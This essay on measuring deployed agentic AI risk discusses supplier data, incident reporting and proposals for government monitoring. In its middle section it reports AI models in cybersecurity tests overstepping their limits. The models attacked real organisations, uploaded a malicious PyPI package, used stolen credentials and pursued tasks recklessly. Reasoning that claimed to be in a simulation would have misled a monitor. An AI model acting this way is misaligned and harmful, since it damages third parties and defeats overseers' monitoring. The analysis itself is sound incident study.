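Diffusion data could help measure exposure to agentic AI risk if they showed which firms depend on which suppliers. The number of firms that use AI is much less useful, since 1,000 firms could use 20 models or just one. UK law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability and bring them under direct oversight. As of April 2026, it had designated none.

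### Real attacks during tests

Some harmful agent activity doesn't belong to any adopter. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company, Irregular, built all the tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional target. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

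In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, one of the two sites from which Stein collected download counts. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and did so in four runs.

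No adoption index would count these events, because no customer had bought the agents, no employee was using them, and the work took place before the models' release or inside a testing programme. Anthropic's data on ordinary coding sessions would not include them either, although the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, far longer than the longest turns in those data.

The victims' records were not much help in detecting the intrusions. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that the two organisations the company had been able to contact hadn't noticed them. Anthropic started looking for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

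The count can also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that appeared to involve it. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

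The four incidents comprised seven runs, but dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and many had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic had also told these models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards it applies to released products. A controlled test is more informative about the chance of failure. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These rates apply only to a very unusual task, and Anthropic is cautious about what they imply for real settings.

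The incidents also show that a model used to label risk can mistake a real attack for a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that a monitor reading this reasoning would have been misled and missed the attack, although Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The opposite error is possible in Anthropic's API data, where many alarming tool calls were probably tests that looked real.

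Classifying the cause was difficult too. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their task recklessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises the shared testing partner and treats the incidents as a supply problem. Both explanations can be true, since the open connection made the attacks possible and the models continued them.

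### Who needs which data?

The people trying to reduce harm need different parts of the formula:

| Who | What they need to know | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that uses agents | How often its agents make costly mistakes | Its own logs, matched to complaints and reversed actions |
| A model provider | Whether customers are misusing its models | Tool calls, account histories and reports of misuse |
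| A financial regulator | Whether many agents could fail or move money together | Agent payments and each firm's AI suppliers |
| An independent researcher | Whether published totals are accurate | Confidential access to a sample of the underlying records |

Much of this data is private. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should therefore collect some of it and connect information about where companies have integrated AI, how people use it, and what incidents and effects follow.

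Combining incident reports with usage data can reverse a conclusion drawn from the reports alone. Suppose reports of mistaken refunds by agents rise from 40 to 60 a month, while the number of refunds that agents issue rises from 10,000 to 30,000. The failure rate has fallen from 0.4% to 0.2%, even though there are more incidents. Total harm has still risen if the average loss is unchanged, so a regulator needs both the number of incidents and the failure rate.

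Stein and colleagues suggest starting with totals such as usage by industry and region, how much applications use tools, and how often a provider's service is unavailable. As one precedent, the UK's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Totals would miss some use, because people can run openly available models on their own computers, where no large company keeps a record.

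Publishing industry totals raises fewer privacy concerns than sharing conversations. Stein and colleagues propose sharing anonymised chat logs only with users' consent, and they acknowledge that people who agree to share may behave differently. Privacy filters can also hide a dangerous use that involves only three customers. For risks like that, giving a few vetted inspectors access to specific records would be more useful than publishing another table.

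Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a breakdown by industry could show competitors where demand is growing or where nobody is selling yet. A government could keep the detailed figures confidential and publish broad totals later. If it kept everything confidential, though, outsiders couldn't check whether officials were putting commercial interests ahead of safety.

Providers' incentive to look safe is harder to deal with. Suppose one provider investigates 10,000 suspicious accounts and finds 500 cases of misuse, while another investigates 100 and finds five. If regulators or customers punish high case counts, the first provider has a reason to investigate less. Reporting the number of investigations beside the number of cases would help, and so would planting test cases to see how many each provider catches.

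When sharing is voluntary, the company chooses which evidence to release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted and says the company shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. These case studies help show how people misuse a model, but they can't establish how common misuse is. Stein and colleagues also warn that the companies most willing to cooperate may not be typical.

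Legal duties can reduce that selection bias. Stein and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, in which Article 72 covers monitoring AI systems after they reach the market and Article 73 covers reporting serious incidents. A duty to report incidents produces data on failures but not on how many actions the systems took. For usage data, Stein and colleagues suggest the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model, which lets the statistics office require businesses to answer surveys.

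In finance, Breeden's letter describes a survey of firms every two years, along with roundtables and regular meetings. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth of these surveys, which the Bank runs with the FCA. The third was in 2024, so the entire 34-fold rise in public payment servers happened between two surveys.
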